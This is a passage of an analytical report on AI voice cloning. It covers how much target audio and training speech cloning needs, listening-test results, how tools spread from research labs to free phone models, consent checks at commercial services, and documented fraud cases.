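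Later systems use clips in several ways. According to OpenAI, Voice Engine starts from random noise and removes it step by step until the result is close to how the person in the clip would say the text. *Voicebox* (2023) matched VALL-E's speaker similarity with about two thirds as much audio of the target. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* describes cloning from either a speaker embedding, for real-time use, or a clip with its transcript, which preserves prosody better.

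An open system from November 2026 complicates the case against small embeddings. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, a model from the company Zyphra that also accepts either a clip or an embedding. The embedding has only 192 numbers, yet clones made with it scored 81.2 out of 100 for similarity, against 69.8 for clones made from the clips. The gap was widest for recordings from everyday settings, perhaps because a raw clip includes background noise.

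The scoring also favours embeddings, because it is done by software that compares embeddings and so largely misses the speaking habits they leave out. Real recordings of the same people scored only 73.8, lower than the clones, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better likeness. Clark and colleagues expect raw clips to give strong results in larger models. Their findings suggest that a small embedding can be an efficient way to use a short clip, even if it leaves most of the information in a long one unused.

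Three papers from 2026 report different points at which more audio stops helping. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer*, software scores levelled off at four seconds and dropped sharply below two. The researchers suspect that the speaker encoder is responsible, rather than the network that generates the sound. Listeners in *MambaVoiceCloning* rated similarity at 3.87 out of 5 with two seconds of audio, 4.02 with six and 4.03 with eight. The Turkish system in *Alania-2* improved from 0.56 with five seconds to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. With a minute of audio, its speech broke down, and software misread almost half the characters.

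*Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS* (2026) tested much longer clips, from 30 seconds to 30 minutes. Voice similarity stayed about the same at every length, but prosody kept getting closer to the target's with clips of up to about ten minutes. Copying how someone speaks therefore takes minutes, though a few seconds may be enough to copy the sound of their voice, which is what a forecast that cloning "now needs 15 seconds" refers to.

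### The speech that took the target's place

VALL-E used more training data than older systems and also had a new design, so comparing them doesn't show how much each change contributed. *MegaTTS 3* (2025) isolates the effect of data by training the same model on 2,000, 40,000, 200,000 and 600,000 hours of speech. Both similarity and intelligibility kept improving as the data increased.

*WavTTS* (2026) reports that a model trained on 585 hours of speech scored only about 0.3 for similarity to new speakers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Training on 100,000 hours gave markedly better results. Roughly doubling the model's size raised similarity with the large dataset but slightly lowered it with the small one, so a bigger model did not make up for a lack of training speech. The large dataset was also more varied, with several languages, which may account for part of the difference.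 *MimicLM* (2026) found that each increase in training data brought a smaller gain, though similarity was still rising at the largest size tested.

Over the same period, developers trained their models on far more speech. The last column below divides each training set's hours of speech by Tacotron 2's 24.6 hours. The result is the number of voices people would have to clone to bring the average down to 24.6 hours of training speech per voice.

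| System | Year | Hours of training speech | Voices needed to average 24.6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacotron 2 | 2017 | 24.6 | 1 |
| Baidu's few-sample cloning | 2018 | 820 | 34 |
| Google's speaker-encoder system | 2018 | About 39,000, nearly all without transcripts | About 1,600 |
| VALL-E | 2023 | 60,000 | About 2,400 |
| Qwen3-TTS | January 2026 | Over 5 million | Over 203,000 |
| ZONOS3-Mini | November 2026 | 6.1 million | About 248,000 |

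Some influential systems released after VALL-E used less training audio than it did. *Training Text-to-Speech Model with Purely Synthetic Data* (2025) lists XTTS-v2 with 16,000 hours and ChatTTS with 40,000. Still, the amount of training audio rose about 248,000-fold from Tacotron 2 to ZONOS3-Mini, while the audio needed from the target fell from hours to seconds.

These totals may be more speech than the models needed, just as 24.6 hours was more than Tacotron 2 needed. *PilotTTS* (2026) used about 200,000 hours and reported higher similarity on a common benchmark than any rival with a published score. Its developers credit careful filtering of the data and a better way of extracting information from the clip. The larger datasets also serve purposes that have little to do with copying one English speaker, such as supporting Qwen3-TTS's ten languages. The amount of pretraining speech needed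 for a given quality may therefore be falling even as the largest datasets grow.

### Who pays for the other six million hours

Let P be the hours of pretraining speech, N the number of voices that people clone with the finished model, and d the length of the clip in hours. The speech used per voice is then

D(N) = P/N + d

Tacotron 2 used all 24.6 hours of its training data for one voice. If ZONOS3-Mini cloned only one voice, D would be 6.1 million hours, or about 700 years of continuous speech. The shared part, P/N, falls below 24.6 hours only after about 248,000 voices. If ten hours would have been enough for Tacotron 2, as tests by Chung and colleagues on its predecessor suggest, the break-even point rises to 610,000 voices. The shared part falls below the length of a 15-second clip only after almost 1.5 billion voices.

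By this measure, short-clip cloning saves speech only if a great many people use the same model. Once the model exists, though, cloning another voice takes only d and a little computing, however high the average is. P matters to whoever has to build the model.

Hours of data are also a poor measure of financial cost. Google had 24.6 hours of speech from a professional speaker, with matching text. VALL-E's developers used 60,000 hours of existing, untranscribed audiobook recordings and transcribed them with software, which must have cost far less per hour than studio work. One dataset can also serve several models, and Zyphra reused the data and labels from its previous system. The fixed cost in money has therefore probably risen much less than 248,000-fold. Part of that cost is computing, which the hours don't measure directly. Zyphra's training run went through all 6.1 million hours ten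 times.

Who pays the fixed cost depends on whether the developer releases the model. A company that keeps its model private can recover the cost through its prices and can refuse customers. The developers of Qwen3-TTS and ZONOS3-Mini instead published the models' weights, the parameters produced by pretraining, so anyone can download the result of training on millions of hours of speech without paying for it. Open models can also make the next system cheaper to build. *Training Text-to-Speech Model with Purely Synthetic Data* used several of them to generate training speech for new models.

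The cost of copying a voice thus moved from each user to a few developers, and once they published their weights, nobody else had to bear it. For another capability to become cheap in the same way, somebody would have to pay for the general model and then give it away. A trend in how much data users must supply doesn't show that either will happen.

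## How convincing short-sample clones are in listening tests

Short clips reduce the data needed for cloning only if the results are as good as those from long recordings. OpenAI's announcement of Voice Engine included no listening scores, so a comparison with Tacotron 2 has to use other systems that clone from a few seconds of audio.

Researchers usually test whether a clone sounds human. They test less often whether it sounds like its target, and mostly with listeners who have never met that person. A clone that does well on both tests may therefore still not fool someone who knows the target well, such as a sister.

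### Five-second clones in 2018

Jia and colleagues cloned 11 people from VCTK, the mostly British set of recordings, using about five seconds of each person's speech. The system read 100 sentences in each voice, and listeners rated the results 4.20 out of 5 for naturalness on average, compared with 4.49 for real recordings. Groups of listeners use the scale differently, so the gap between synthetic and real speech within one test is a safer measure than the score. That gap was 0.05 for Tacotron 2, the single-voice system, and 0.29 for the five-second clones. Jia and colleagues acknowledged that their system, unlike Tacotron 2, fell short of human naturalness, and attributed this to poorer recordings and far less speech from each person.

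The likeness was much weaker. Listeners rated the clones' similarity to their targets at 3.28, against 4.67 for two real clips of one speaker and 2.25 for two different people of the same gender. The clones' score was a little over 40 per cent of the way from the different-speaker rating to the same-speaker rating. Accent explains part of the shortfall. The speaker encoder was trained only on North American speech, so some clones had the wrong accent, and listeners weren't told whether to consider accent when judging similarity.

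Software could tell the clones from the originals with few errors. Jia and colleagues tested a speaker-verification program on ten real audiobook readers and a clone of each, treating them as 20 separate voices. The program's equal error rate, the rate at the setting where false matches and false rejections are equally common, was 2.86 per cent. Each clone resembled its target but resembled other clips of the same clone even more, so five seconds of audio in 2018 did not achieve the same result as 25 hours had.

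### Parity with real recordings

Microsoft's later systems narrowed the gap on the same VCTK recordings.

| System | Year | Audio of the target | Naturalness compared with real speech | Similarity of clones | Similarity of real clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's speaker-encoder system | 2018 | 5 seconds | 0.29 lower (separate ratings) | 3.28 | 4.67 |
| VALL-E | 2023 | 3 seconds | 0.04 higher (side by side) | 3.81 | 4.29 |
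| VALL-E 2 | 2024 | 3 seconds | 0.16 to 0.21 higher (side by side) | 4.42 to 4.47 | 4.47 |

In the side-by-side tests, listeners compared a clone with a real recording and scored their preference from −3 to 3. The 0.04 preference for VALL-E was not statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues thought that short sentences and some noisy real recordings had helped their system. With audiobook readers, listeners preferred the real speech by 0.17, though they rated similarity at 4.38 for VALL-E and 4.5 for real clips. Only 12 people judged naturalness and six judged similarity. VALL-E also slurred, dropped or repeated some words. Speech-recognition software got 5.9 per cent of the words wrong in VALL-E's speech, compared with 2.2 per cent in real recordings.

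Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) claimed in *VALL-E 2* that their system was the first to match human speech when cloning a voice from a short clip, meaning that it scored at least as well as real recordings on accuracy, naturalness and similarity. They used 20 American listeners and one sentence from each of 40 audiobook readers and 60 VCTK speakers, and they limited the claim to those two datasets. On audiobook text, speech-recognition software mistranscribed about as few words from VALL-E 2 as from real readers. On VCTK text, it mistranscribed 0.9 per cent of words from VALL-E 2, against 0.3 per cent from real speech, unless VALL-E 2 made five attempts at each sentence and kept the best.

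The similarity scores for the audiobook readers look too high, because VALL-E 2 scored 4.61 and real recordings of the same people scored only 4.13. Listeners compared each sample with the clip the system had copied, and a clone tends to keep that clip's tone and background sound. A second real recording may have neither. Jia and colleagues noticed that audiobook readers vary their voices a great deal between sentences and sometimes imitate a character of another gender. A high score in this test therefore means that the clone closely matches one clip, which is easier than matching the person's voice across recordings.

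Parity also disappeared when the clips got longer. With five seconds of a VCTK speaker, the two versions of VALL-E 2 scored 4.28 and 4.14 for similarity, while real speech scored 4.53. With ten seconds, they scored 3.95 and 4.26, against 4.74 for real speech. The longer clips probably gave listeners more to compare with, so they heard differences they had missed with three seconds. The clones themselves probably weren't getting worse, because software rated them as closer to the target when the clip was longer.

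Results also vary a good deal between tests. When Chen and colleagues retrained the original VALL-E on similar data and tested it with their own listeners, its clones from three-second VCTK samples scored within 0.15 points of real speech for similarity. The gap in the original test was 0.48 points.

### What independent listeners hear

Developers choose their own test sentences and comparison recordings, so tests by outsiders are a useful check. In many of these, listeners judge only whether a voice is real. In *Warning* (2023), Mai, Bray and colleagues played 529 people genuine and synthetic speech in English or Mandarin. Listeners spotted 73 per cent of the fakes, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. The study used one English and one Mandarin voice, so it can't show how well cloning works across different people.

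The most informative study for short clips is Barrington, Cooper and Farid's *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025). They cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs' instant cloning service, using two recordings of each person. Clips in the study averaged 5.4 seconds, so the two recordings probably totaled about ten seconds. One group of listeners judged identity, and another judged whether the voices were real.

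The 304 people in the identity group heard pairs of clips with different words and decided whether the same person was speaking. They weren't told that some voices were synthetic. The median listener answered "same" for 100 per cent of pairs in which both clips were real and came from one person, 83 per cent of pairs in which one clip was a clone of the other speaker, and 11 per cent of pairs from two different people with similar voices. Many could still hear something odd in the clones, since only 27 per cent of listeners accepted every clone as the same person, while 59 per cent accepted every real pair.

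In the other group, 300 people heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61 per cent of the clones and 67 per cent of the real voices, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The clones therefore passed as real 39 per cent of the time, well short of the 67 per cent for real voices, even though a fifth of the listeners did no better than chance on the clones. Listeners did better with longer clips and with spontaneous speech, which the developers' tests leave out because they use read sentences.

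Barrington and colleagues cite earlier studies of less advanced synthetic voices, in which listeners were 70 to 80 per cent accurate. Accuracy was lower in their own test, which is consistent with clones having improved, but the voices and tasks differed too much to show a trend.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that clones can sound as real as human voices and that listeners struggled to tell them apart. Fifty British listeners heard 40 people from the VCTK speech corpus and 40 ElevenLabs clones of them, each speaking one sentence. The researchers found no sign that listeners judged the clones to be more human than the real voices, an effect called hyperrealism that has been seen with AI-generated faces. But they made each clone from around four minutes of speech, 16 times as much as Voice Engine needs. They also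 discarded or repaired flawed clips and removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings. A careful forger would edit a clone in the same way, but the editing may have made the real voices sound less human.

Training doesn't seem to help listeners much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, people could not tell AI voices from human ones before or after a brief training session. After training, their brain responses to the two began to differ, which suggests that there was an audible difference but that listeners couldn't use it to tell the voices apart.

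### Listeners who know the person

The listeners in these studies were strangers to the speakers. A parent who gets a call in their child's cloned voice can compare it with years of memories, including how the child laughs, hesitates and argues. Listeners became harder to satisfy when VALL-E 2's clips grew from three to ten seconds, so people who know the target well are probably harder to fool than strangers.

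The closest evidence comes from studies of politicians, whose voices many listeners know. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 2,215 people. Participants found fabricated speeches harder to spot when the audio was synthetic than when it was recorded by a voice actor. According to Barrington and colleagues, people were right at least 80 per cent of the time with full video and did worse with audio alone, though still better than chance. However, knowing a politician's public voice is different from knowing a daughter's, and listeners can also reject a speech because the politician would never say it.

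Test conditions differ from a scam call in ways that work against the victim. Most listeners in these studies knew that some voices were fake and had nothing at stake. A person who picks up the phone expects a human, may be frightened, and hears the voice over a poor connection. Known frauds show that clones can succeed in those conditions, but the listening tests don't measure how often they do.

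### Why software scores can't settle it

Many recent papers rely on software that compares speaker embeddings, which is cheap and consistent. Its scores can be higher or lower than listeners' judgments would suggest. VALL-E 2's clones of VCTK speakers, made from three-second samples, scored 0.447 and real recordings scored 0.623, although listeners heard almost no difference in likeness.

ZONOS3-Mini's clones outscored real recordings of the same speakers by 7.4 points on average. The clones scored higher on clean, read speech (83.4 to 70.7), but the real recordings scored higher in everyday settings (79.3 to 77.3). In the comparison by Clark and colleagues, 12 of the 16 open-system configurations beat real speech on average, but none did on the everyday recordings.

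Copying the clip probably explains much of the result here too. Clark and colleagues found that clones from an earlier version of ZONOS3-Mini scored 58.0 against the clip they were made from and 52.2 against another recording of the same person. Zyphra's final training also rewarded the model for scoring well on the same similarity software later used to evaluate it, but that training raised the average only from 79.8 to 81.2, so it can't account for most of the lead over real speech.

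Detection software provides separate evidence about whether any trace of synthesis remains. In *RVCBench*, Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran nine detectors on clones from 18 open models. The median equal error rate across the detectors ranged from under 1 per cent for OZSpeech to 41 per cent for Qwen3-TTS, where 50 per cent would be guessing. Depending on the model, these detectors had an easier or harder job than Google's program in 2018, and they had no enrolled sample of each clone to work from. Even so, the best open clones now leave little that a general-purpose detector can reliably find, though some recent ones are still easy to catch.

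### What a few seconds still can't provide

Most of these tests used short, neutral sentences and clean clips. Jin and colleagues tested cloning under harder conditions, with 14,370 test items from 204 speakers, and scored most of them with software. Cloning quality improved quickly until clips reached 8 to 12 seconds and slowly after that, though some of the stronger models kept improving.

Clones of Indian-accented speakers were the most distorted on average, but several accents had only one speaker, so the ranking may not hold more widely. In an AI judge's ratings, the clones matched the mood of ordinary sentences better than that of scripts from real scam calls, which are full of urgency and fear. This matters for fraud because a caller pretending to be a kidnapped relative has to sound terrified. A longer recording could help with both accent and emotion if it contained more of the person's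 accent and some strong emotion.

Every model made more mistakes with words in long passages, and more audio of the target can't fix this because the problem lies in the general model. Background noise in the clip distorted many models' output, and a second speaker in the background made all of them worse. A longer recording helps indirectly with background sound, because the user can pick the best part. In tests of the Turkish system *Alania-2*, the cleanest 20 seconds of a recording gave a similarity score of 0.672, against 0.637 for the first 20 seconds. Noise only 12 decibels quieter than the speech made the system skip 29 to 49 per cent of the words.

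*Alania-2* also compares instant clones with fine-tuned ones, which need one to five minutes of speech and about two minutes of training on one data-centre graphics processor. For four speakers, fine-tuning raised similarity from 0.651 to 0.770. Software scored the clones against a recording the system had not used, so copying the clip can't explain the gain. More audio was not always better, since one person's clone scored 0.72 after training on 78 seconds and 0.68 after training on 580 seconds. The developers suspect that matching the recording session matters more than length. They sell the system and have not yet run a test with many listeners, but they advise against reading much into differences under 0.05, and the gain from fine-tuning was more than twice that. Someone with a few minutes of a person's speech can still make a noticeably closer copy than someone with 15 seconds.

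### When a few seconds matched 25 hours

Voice cloning from a few seconds of audio reached roughly the quality of Tacotron 2 in 2023 or 2024. Listeners slightly preferred real speech to Tacotron 2. In January 2023, they showed a similarly slight preference for real speech over VALL-E's clones of audiobook readers, and no preference when the clones were of VCTK speakers. VALL-E made too many mistakes with words to count as a full match, but VALL-E 2 largely removed them in 2024. The date is approximate because none of these tests had the same listeners judge both Tacotron 2 and a short-clip clone. It also holds only for short English sentences, read aloud and judged by people who didn't know the speakers.

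Ten hours of speech was probably enough to reach Tacotron 2's quality, so the amount needed for that quality fell from ten hours to three seconds, a factor of 12,000. If that took from December 2017 until some time between January 2023 and mid-2024, the requirement halved every four and a half to six months. The forecast's first premise, that data requirements fell several thousandfold in about six years, therefore still holds for this narrow kind of speech.

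The published clip lengths barely fell after mid-2018, but most of the fall in the audio needed for a given quality came later. By 2021, a newer design could match with 15 minutes of audio what had previously taken ten hours, so the requirement had halved about five times in three and a half years. It then halved about eight more times, to three seconds, in only two or three years. This curve rests on three points from different tests, so it is uncertain, but the reason for its shape is clear enough. The early systems accepted lower quality in order to use short clips, and later ones had to recover that quality.

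Systems could clone a voice from a few seconds of audio by 2018, but the clones were not convincing in listening tests until about 2023. Judging by clip length alone would therefore date convincing clones too early, and their diffusion lag should be counted from about 2023.

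## How long it took for cloning tools to become free and easy to use

Voice clones made from short clips became convincing in about 2023, and the public could buy similar tools almost immediately. Free software that could make such clones on a home computer followed one to three years later.

### From research papers to phones

In 2018 the Baidu and Google teams published papers and audio samples but no code. Anyone who wanted Google's five-second system had to rebuild it from the paper and find enough speech to train it. Corentin Jemine, a master's student at the University of Liège, did this in 2019, about a year after Google's paper, and put the result online for free. Users needed some programming knowledge and, in practice, a good graphics card. Google's own clones sounded only moderately similar to the target voices, so even a perfect copy of the system would have fooled few people.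 Volkert and Ajder still found free voice software rudimentary in 2020.

The free website 15.ai, which opened in 2020, required no skill or hardware. Visitors typed a sentence and heard a cartoon or video game character read it. The site made good synthetic speech easy to get, but it did not make cloning easier, because the developer chose the voices and visitors could not upload recordings of anyone else.

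ElevenLabs, a start-up, opened a public beta in January 2023 that offered free voice cloning. Users could upload a short recording in a web browser and get a clone back, without programming or special hardware. By March 2025 it charged $5 for a custom clone, according to NBC Miami, and four of its competitors charged nothing.

A company that runs a cloning service can refuse customers, monitor what they generate or shut the service down, but nobody has that control over an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Capable open-weight voice models appeared from 2024 on. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* of January 2026 describes models that Alibaba released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. In Alibaba's own tests, the clones scored higher for speaker similarity than those of the commercial services ElevenLabs and MiniMax in all ten languages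 tested.

Generating speech was still slow on ordinary machines in August 2026, when the free web page SoundTools.io took at least a minute to produce one sentence on its high-quality setting. Three months later, Clark and colleagues at Zyphra released ZONOS3-Mini, which generates speech in real time on a Pixel 9 phone and a MacBook Air laptop, with the first sound arriving in under 0.8 seconds on the phone and under 0.45 on the laptop. The smallest version is 0.66 gigabytes, with no measurable loss of intelligibility. On one data-centre processor, the full model can produce up to 457 seconds of speech every second when it handles many requests at once, so the cost of generating speech barely limits someone who wants to make thousands of calls.

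Clark and colleagues also compared ZONOS3-Mini with paid services in English, German, Spanish and Chinese, using software to score each clone's similarity to the original voice out of 100. On clean recordings it scored 83.1, against 82.9 for ElevenLabs and 85.0 for Cartesia. On recordings from everyday settings it scored 77.5, slightly ahead of Cartesia's 76.4, but it got 5.0 per cent of words wrong, compared with about 3 per cent for the two paid services. The software tends to give higher scores to clones made from speaker embeddings, as ZONOS3-Mini's were, so its small leads are weak evidence that it was better. Still, by late 2026 a free model running on a phone was at least close to the best paid services.

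| Date | Way to clone a voice | Price | Hardware and skill | Check on consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rebuild a system from a paper | Cost of a research project | Research team, many processors | None |
| 2019 | Public copy of Google's system | Free | Graphics card, some programming | None |
| 2020 | 15.ai | Free | Web browser | Developer chose the voices |
| March 2025 | Six commercial services | Free to $5 | Web browser | A ticked box at four of them |
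| January 2026 | Qwen3-TTS | Free | Own computer, some technical skill | No company involved |
| July 2026 | Speechify Studio | $19 a month | Web browser | A ticked box |
| November 2026 | ZONOS3-Mini | Free | Laptop or phone | No company involved |

The price of a hosted service depends on business decisions as well as technology, and it can rise. Speechify was one of the four companies that let people create a clone for free in March 2025. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), Speechify's free plans excluded cloning by July 2026, and the cheapest plan that included it cost $19 a month, billed as $228 for a full year. The two reports may describe different Speechify products, but a forecaster who followed only Speechify would conclude that cloning was getting more expensive.

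### How far the public was behind the laboratories

Four models from this period never went on general release: OpenAI's Voice Engine, Meta's Voicebox, and Microsoft's VALL-E and VALL-E 2. It is unclear when a public tool first matched each of them, so it is hard to measure how long their capabilities took to spread. Nobody seems to have tested the withheld models and the public tools of the time with the same listeners.

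The first paid service to match VALL-E may have been ElevenLabs' beta, which opened in the same month that Microsoft published VALL-E, but there are no matched scores from that month to compare the two. The best listening evidence on ElevenLabs comes from a 2025 test of a later version, in which Barrington and colleagues found that listeners usually accepted a clone as the person it copied. The lag for VALL-E is therefore under a month if the beta was already as good, and about two years if the service caught up only shortly before the test.

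The earliest free model with useful scores is VibeVoice, which Microsoft itself published in August 2025. In the tests by Clark and colleagues, its clones scored higher than real recordings for similarity on clean, read speech (82.2), but well below them on everyday recordings (65.2). The clean recordings make the fairer comparison with VALL-E 2, because Chen and colleagues showed that model matching human speech only on read sentences. The comparison is still loose, since software judged VibeVoice and listeners judged VALL-E 2. Earlier open models may also have been good enough, so the figures in the last column are upper limits.

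| Withheld model | Demonstrated | Months until a paid service, if ElevenLabs' beta was comparable | Months until a free model, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice Engine (OpenAI) | Late 2022, announced March 2024 | 1 to 3 | About 33 |
| VALL-E (Microsoft) | January 2023 | Under 1 | 31 |
| Voicebox (Meta) | June 2023 | 0 (beta opened 5 months earlier) | 26 |
| VALL-E 2 (Microsoft) | June 2024 | Not known | 14 |

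The upper limits get shorter down the table only because each model appeared later and the end point stays the same, so they aren't evidence that diffusion was speeding up.

ElevenLabs released its beta less than a month after VALL-E, too soon to have copied it, so the start-up must have built its system independently. Much of the apparent diffusion of voice cloning was therefore several groups reaching the same quality at about the same time, with at least one of them willing to sell. By contrast, the beta came 55 months after Google's five-second paper of June 2018. Most of that time passed before anybody made short-clip cloning work well, and the public got access soon afterwards.

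### What became of Voice Engine

OpenAI planned to offer Voice Engine to developers on 7 March 2024 under the name Custom Voices, according to BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025), which drew on TechCrunch's reporting. The first users would have been 100 developers whose apps had a social benefit or used the technology responsibly. OpenAI had set prices starting at $15 per million tokens (small units of text). It postponed the launch and announced Voice Engine later that month, but opened no sign-ups. In May 2025 only a short list of partners had access.

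The name Custom Voices returned later that year. In December, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access, though still only for "eligible customers". In September 2026, OpenAI added custom voices to its latest conversational model (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*).

OpenAI still restricts cloning from a recording to eligible customers, who must apply through its sales team, according to its developer documentation. Each organisation can create at most 20 such voices. The speaker must record a set sentence giving consent, and the system rejects a voice sample that doesn't match that recording. All API customers can create a voice from a written description, but this doesn't copy a particular person's voice.

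OpenAI has released voice cloning to selected businesses but never to the public. The Custom Voices documentation recommends a recording of 10 to 60 seconds, so OpenAI's cloning product has not moved towards shorter clips since 2024, when the company announced Voice Engine with a 15-second clip. The documentation doesn't mention Voice Engine, and the model behind Custom Voices may be quite different.

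The consent recording is close to what OpenAI proposed in March 2024, when it said any wide release should verify that speakers were knowingly adding their voices. OpenAI also wanted a "no-go voice list" to block imitations of prominent people. Its partners at the time had to get explicit consent from each speaker and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated, and they could not let their own users create voices. xAI has since let users clone voices in its web console from clips of up to 120 seconds, and reserves only the automated route for enterprise customers.

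### The checks that stood in the way

In March 2025, Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, examined six commercial voice-cloning services: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. According to its report *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, four did not take basic steps to stop people from cloning a voice without permission. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reports that the testers "easily" cloned voices on those four from publicly available audio.

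According to NBC Miami, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify asked users to tick a box to confirm they had the speaker's permission. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers easily got around this, so NBC counts five companies with weak safeguards rather than four. Descript asked the speaker to record a specific consent statement, which NBC judged somewhat effective. Even that check depends partly on other companies, because a clone made on a less careful service might be able to read the statement.

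Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* points out that the test was small and relied partly on the companies' own reports, and that some companies did not respond. The test can't show how many people cloned a voice without permission, but a handful of successful attempts is enough to show that a person could.

The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, published a similar test of Speechify alone in July 2026. Law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, had prepared it as a draft complaint to regulators, so it was meant to make a case against the company. They found that opening an account took only an email address and that a clip of 5 to 60 seconds was enough to clone a voice. As in the Consumer Reports test sixteen months earlier, users only had to tick a box to claim they had the right to a voice, and the company did not verify the claim. The students cloned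 the voices of a private person and a public figure. They also had the service read out scripts from known scams, and it did not block them.

These results show that by 2025 little remained of the skill and money barriers that had protected most people in 2019. A person with a web browser and a recording from social media could clone a voice for free, and the main obstacle was having to make a false statement on a form.

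### Did withholding the models buy any time?

OpenAI said it was not releasing Voice Engine widely because of the risk of misuse, particularly in an election year. But anyone it turned away could already get voice cloning elsewhere. On the day of the announcement, Fortune (2024) noted that a number of start-ups sold voice cloning and that some of it was open to the public. ElevenLabs' beta was by then 14 months old. Two months later, Michigan Public's *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (2024) reported that some of the most popular tools let users impersonate political leaders.

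Microsoft published its methods but did not release its models. Chen and colleagues call VALL-E 2 "purely a research project", and Microsoft says on its project page that it has no plans for wider public access. But the VALL-E 2 paper describes the design and training procedure and names the collection of audiobook recordings used. The researchers say training needs only recordings with matching text, which makes the data much easier to prepare. They also list nine later systems that adopted VALL-E's general approach in less than a year and a half. Keeping the parameters private while publishing the method delays competent rivals, who must spend time and money rebuilding the system. It also keeps out people who could only have used a finished product, but ElevenLabs was already selling one to them.

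OpenAI's decision not to release Voice Engine may have kept some casual users away from cloning in 2024, since the company had a huge customer base and planned to charge very little. BGR argued that a release would have made life even easier for criminals. But the effect can't have lasted long, because by March 2025 four of the six services offered clones for free and none of the six required any technical skill.

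On a more favourable reading, OpenAI gave society some warning and others wasted it. OpenAI began showing the technology to senior policymakers in the summer of 2023. In March 2024 it publicly urged banks to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, the public to learn what AI could fake, and developers to find better ways to trace a recording's origin.

The legal response was patchy. In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission banned robocalls that use voices made with AI, according to Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine*. The Consumer Federation of America cites laws against AI impersonation in Tennessee, Pennsylvania and Washington. NBC Miami found few federal rules for the industry in 2025, after President Trump revoked an executive order that contained some safety requirements. Most companies could decide for themselves how carefully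 to check consent.

The argument that companies wasted time is strongest for those consent checks. Descript showed in 2025 that a company could require a recorded statement and still run a cloning business. Such checks do the most good while commercial websites are the easiest source of a convincing clone. This was the case from January 2023 until free models caught up, at most about two and a half years later. Most of the companies that Consumer Reports tested did not add such a check in that period, and someone who fails one today can use a free model instead. But companies had this time because free models lagged behind paid services, and OpenAI's decision to withhold Voice Engine did not lengthen it.

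## Recorded fraud and impersonation, compared with what was predicted

From early 2023, anyone with a web browser could clone a voice from a short recording. The forecast's third premise is that this wider access led to more misuse. Researchers had been predicting misuse since 2017, so their predictions can be compared with the later record.

### What people expected

In *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), Allen and Chan expected that even amateurs would soon be able to forge audio and video at scale, eroding trust in recorded evidence. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which Clark helped write, looked about five years ahead. It noted that most people can't imitate another person's voice, but that software was learning to do so. The researchers saw no obvious reason why the software's output could not become indistinguishable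 from real recordings.

Both reports were about right on the technology. The second was published in February 2018, and VALL-E and the ElevenLabs beta appeared in January 2023, a month short of five years later. Neither report predicted when forged voices would cause a given amount of harm.

People who put dates on the harm were too early. Political Wire's *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections* (2018) quotes Wired on a wager, also covered by IEEE Spectrum, in which the Yale law researcher Rebecca Crootof bet that a deepfake video would disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world before the end of 2018, and would get more than two million views before anyone debunked it. InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* discusses a disputed clip of the reporter Jim Acosta from that autumn, but the clip was an ordinary recording with part of it sped up.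 Crootof appears to have lost the bet. Others chose later dates. *Deepfake videos get weaponised*, from the British innovation foundation Nesta, predicted that this would happen in 2019, and The Next Web's *Experts warn DeepFakes could influence 2020 US election* (2018) looked ahead to the next presidential race.

These bets were mostly about video and politics, but the first documented cases involved money. In 2020 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, noted the first public cases of deepfakes used for fraud and extortion. It rated the financial threat as low at the time and found that industry experts disagreed widely about how much it would grow.

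Ovadya and Whittlestone gave no date in 2019, but they warned against treating a lack of misuse as a sign of safety, because a capability that nobody has abused may be years from use or may need only an easy-to-use product before people abuse it. They cited Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expression in live video, which had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy tool. They also wrote that criminals were already using synthetic voices for financial crime.

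### The best-known cases

The most famous early case dates from March 2019. According to the Wall Street Journal, the head of a British energy firm took a call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company, and sent €220,000 (about $243,000) to a supposed supplier in Hungary. He recognised the slight German accent and the melody of his boss's voice. When the caller asked for a second payment, he grew suspicious and didn't send it.

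Nobody seems to have confirmed that the voice was cloned. The public evidence is the victim's recollection and the opinion of the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, with no recording for others to test. Cloning was possible, since commercial voice software already existed and an executive's speeches might supply plenty of audio, but a good human mimic could also have imitated the voice. The case is therefore a doubtful starting point for AI voice fraud in a forecast, although writers often use it as one.

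Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026), in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, cite a much larger fraud, in which criminals used synthetic voices of executives to authorise transfers of more than $35 million. Their study draws on 569 incidents from sources that include an AI incident database, the FBI and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. It also uses 1,067 reports collected directly from Americans, among them voice actors and political staff. The researchers list 82 kinds of risk. Their data are good for classifying harms but can't show how common any of them is in the population.

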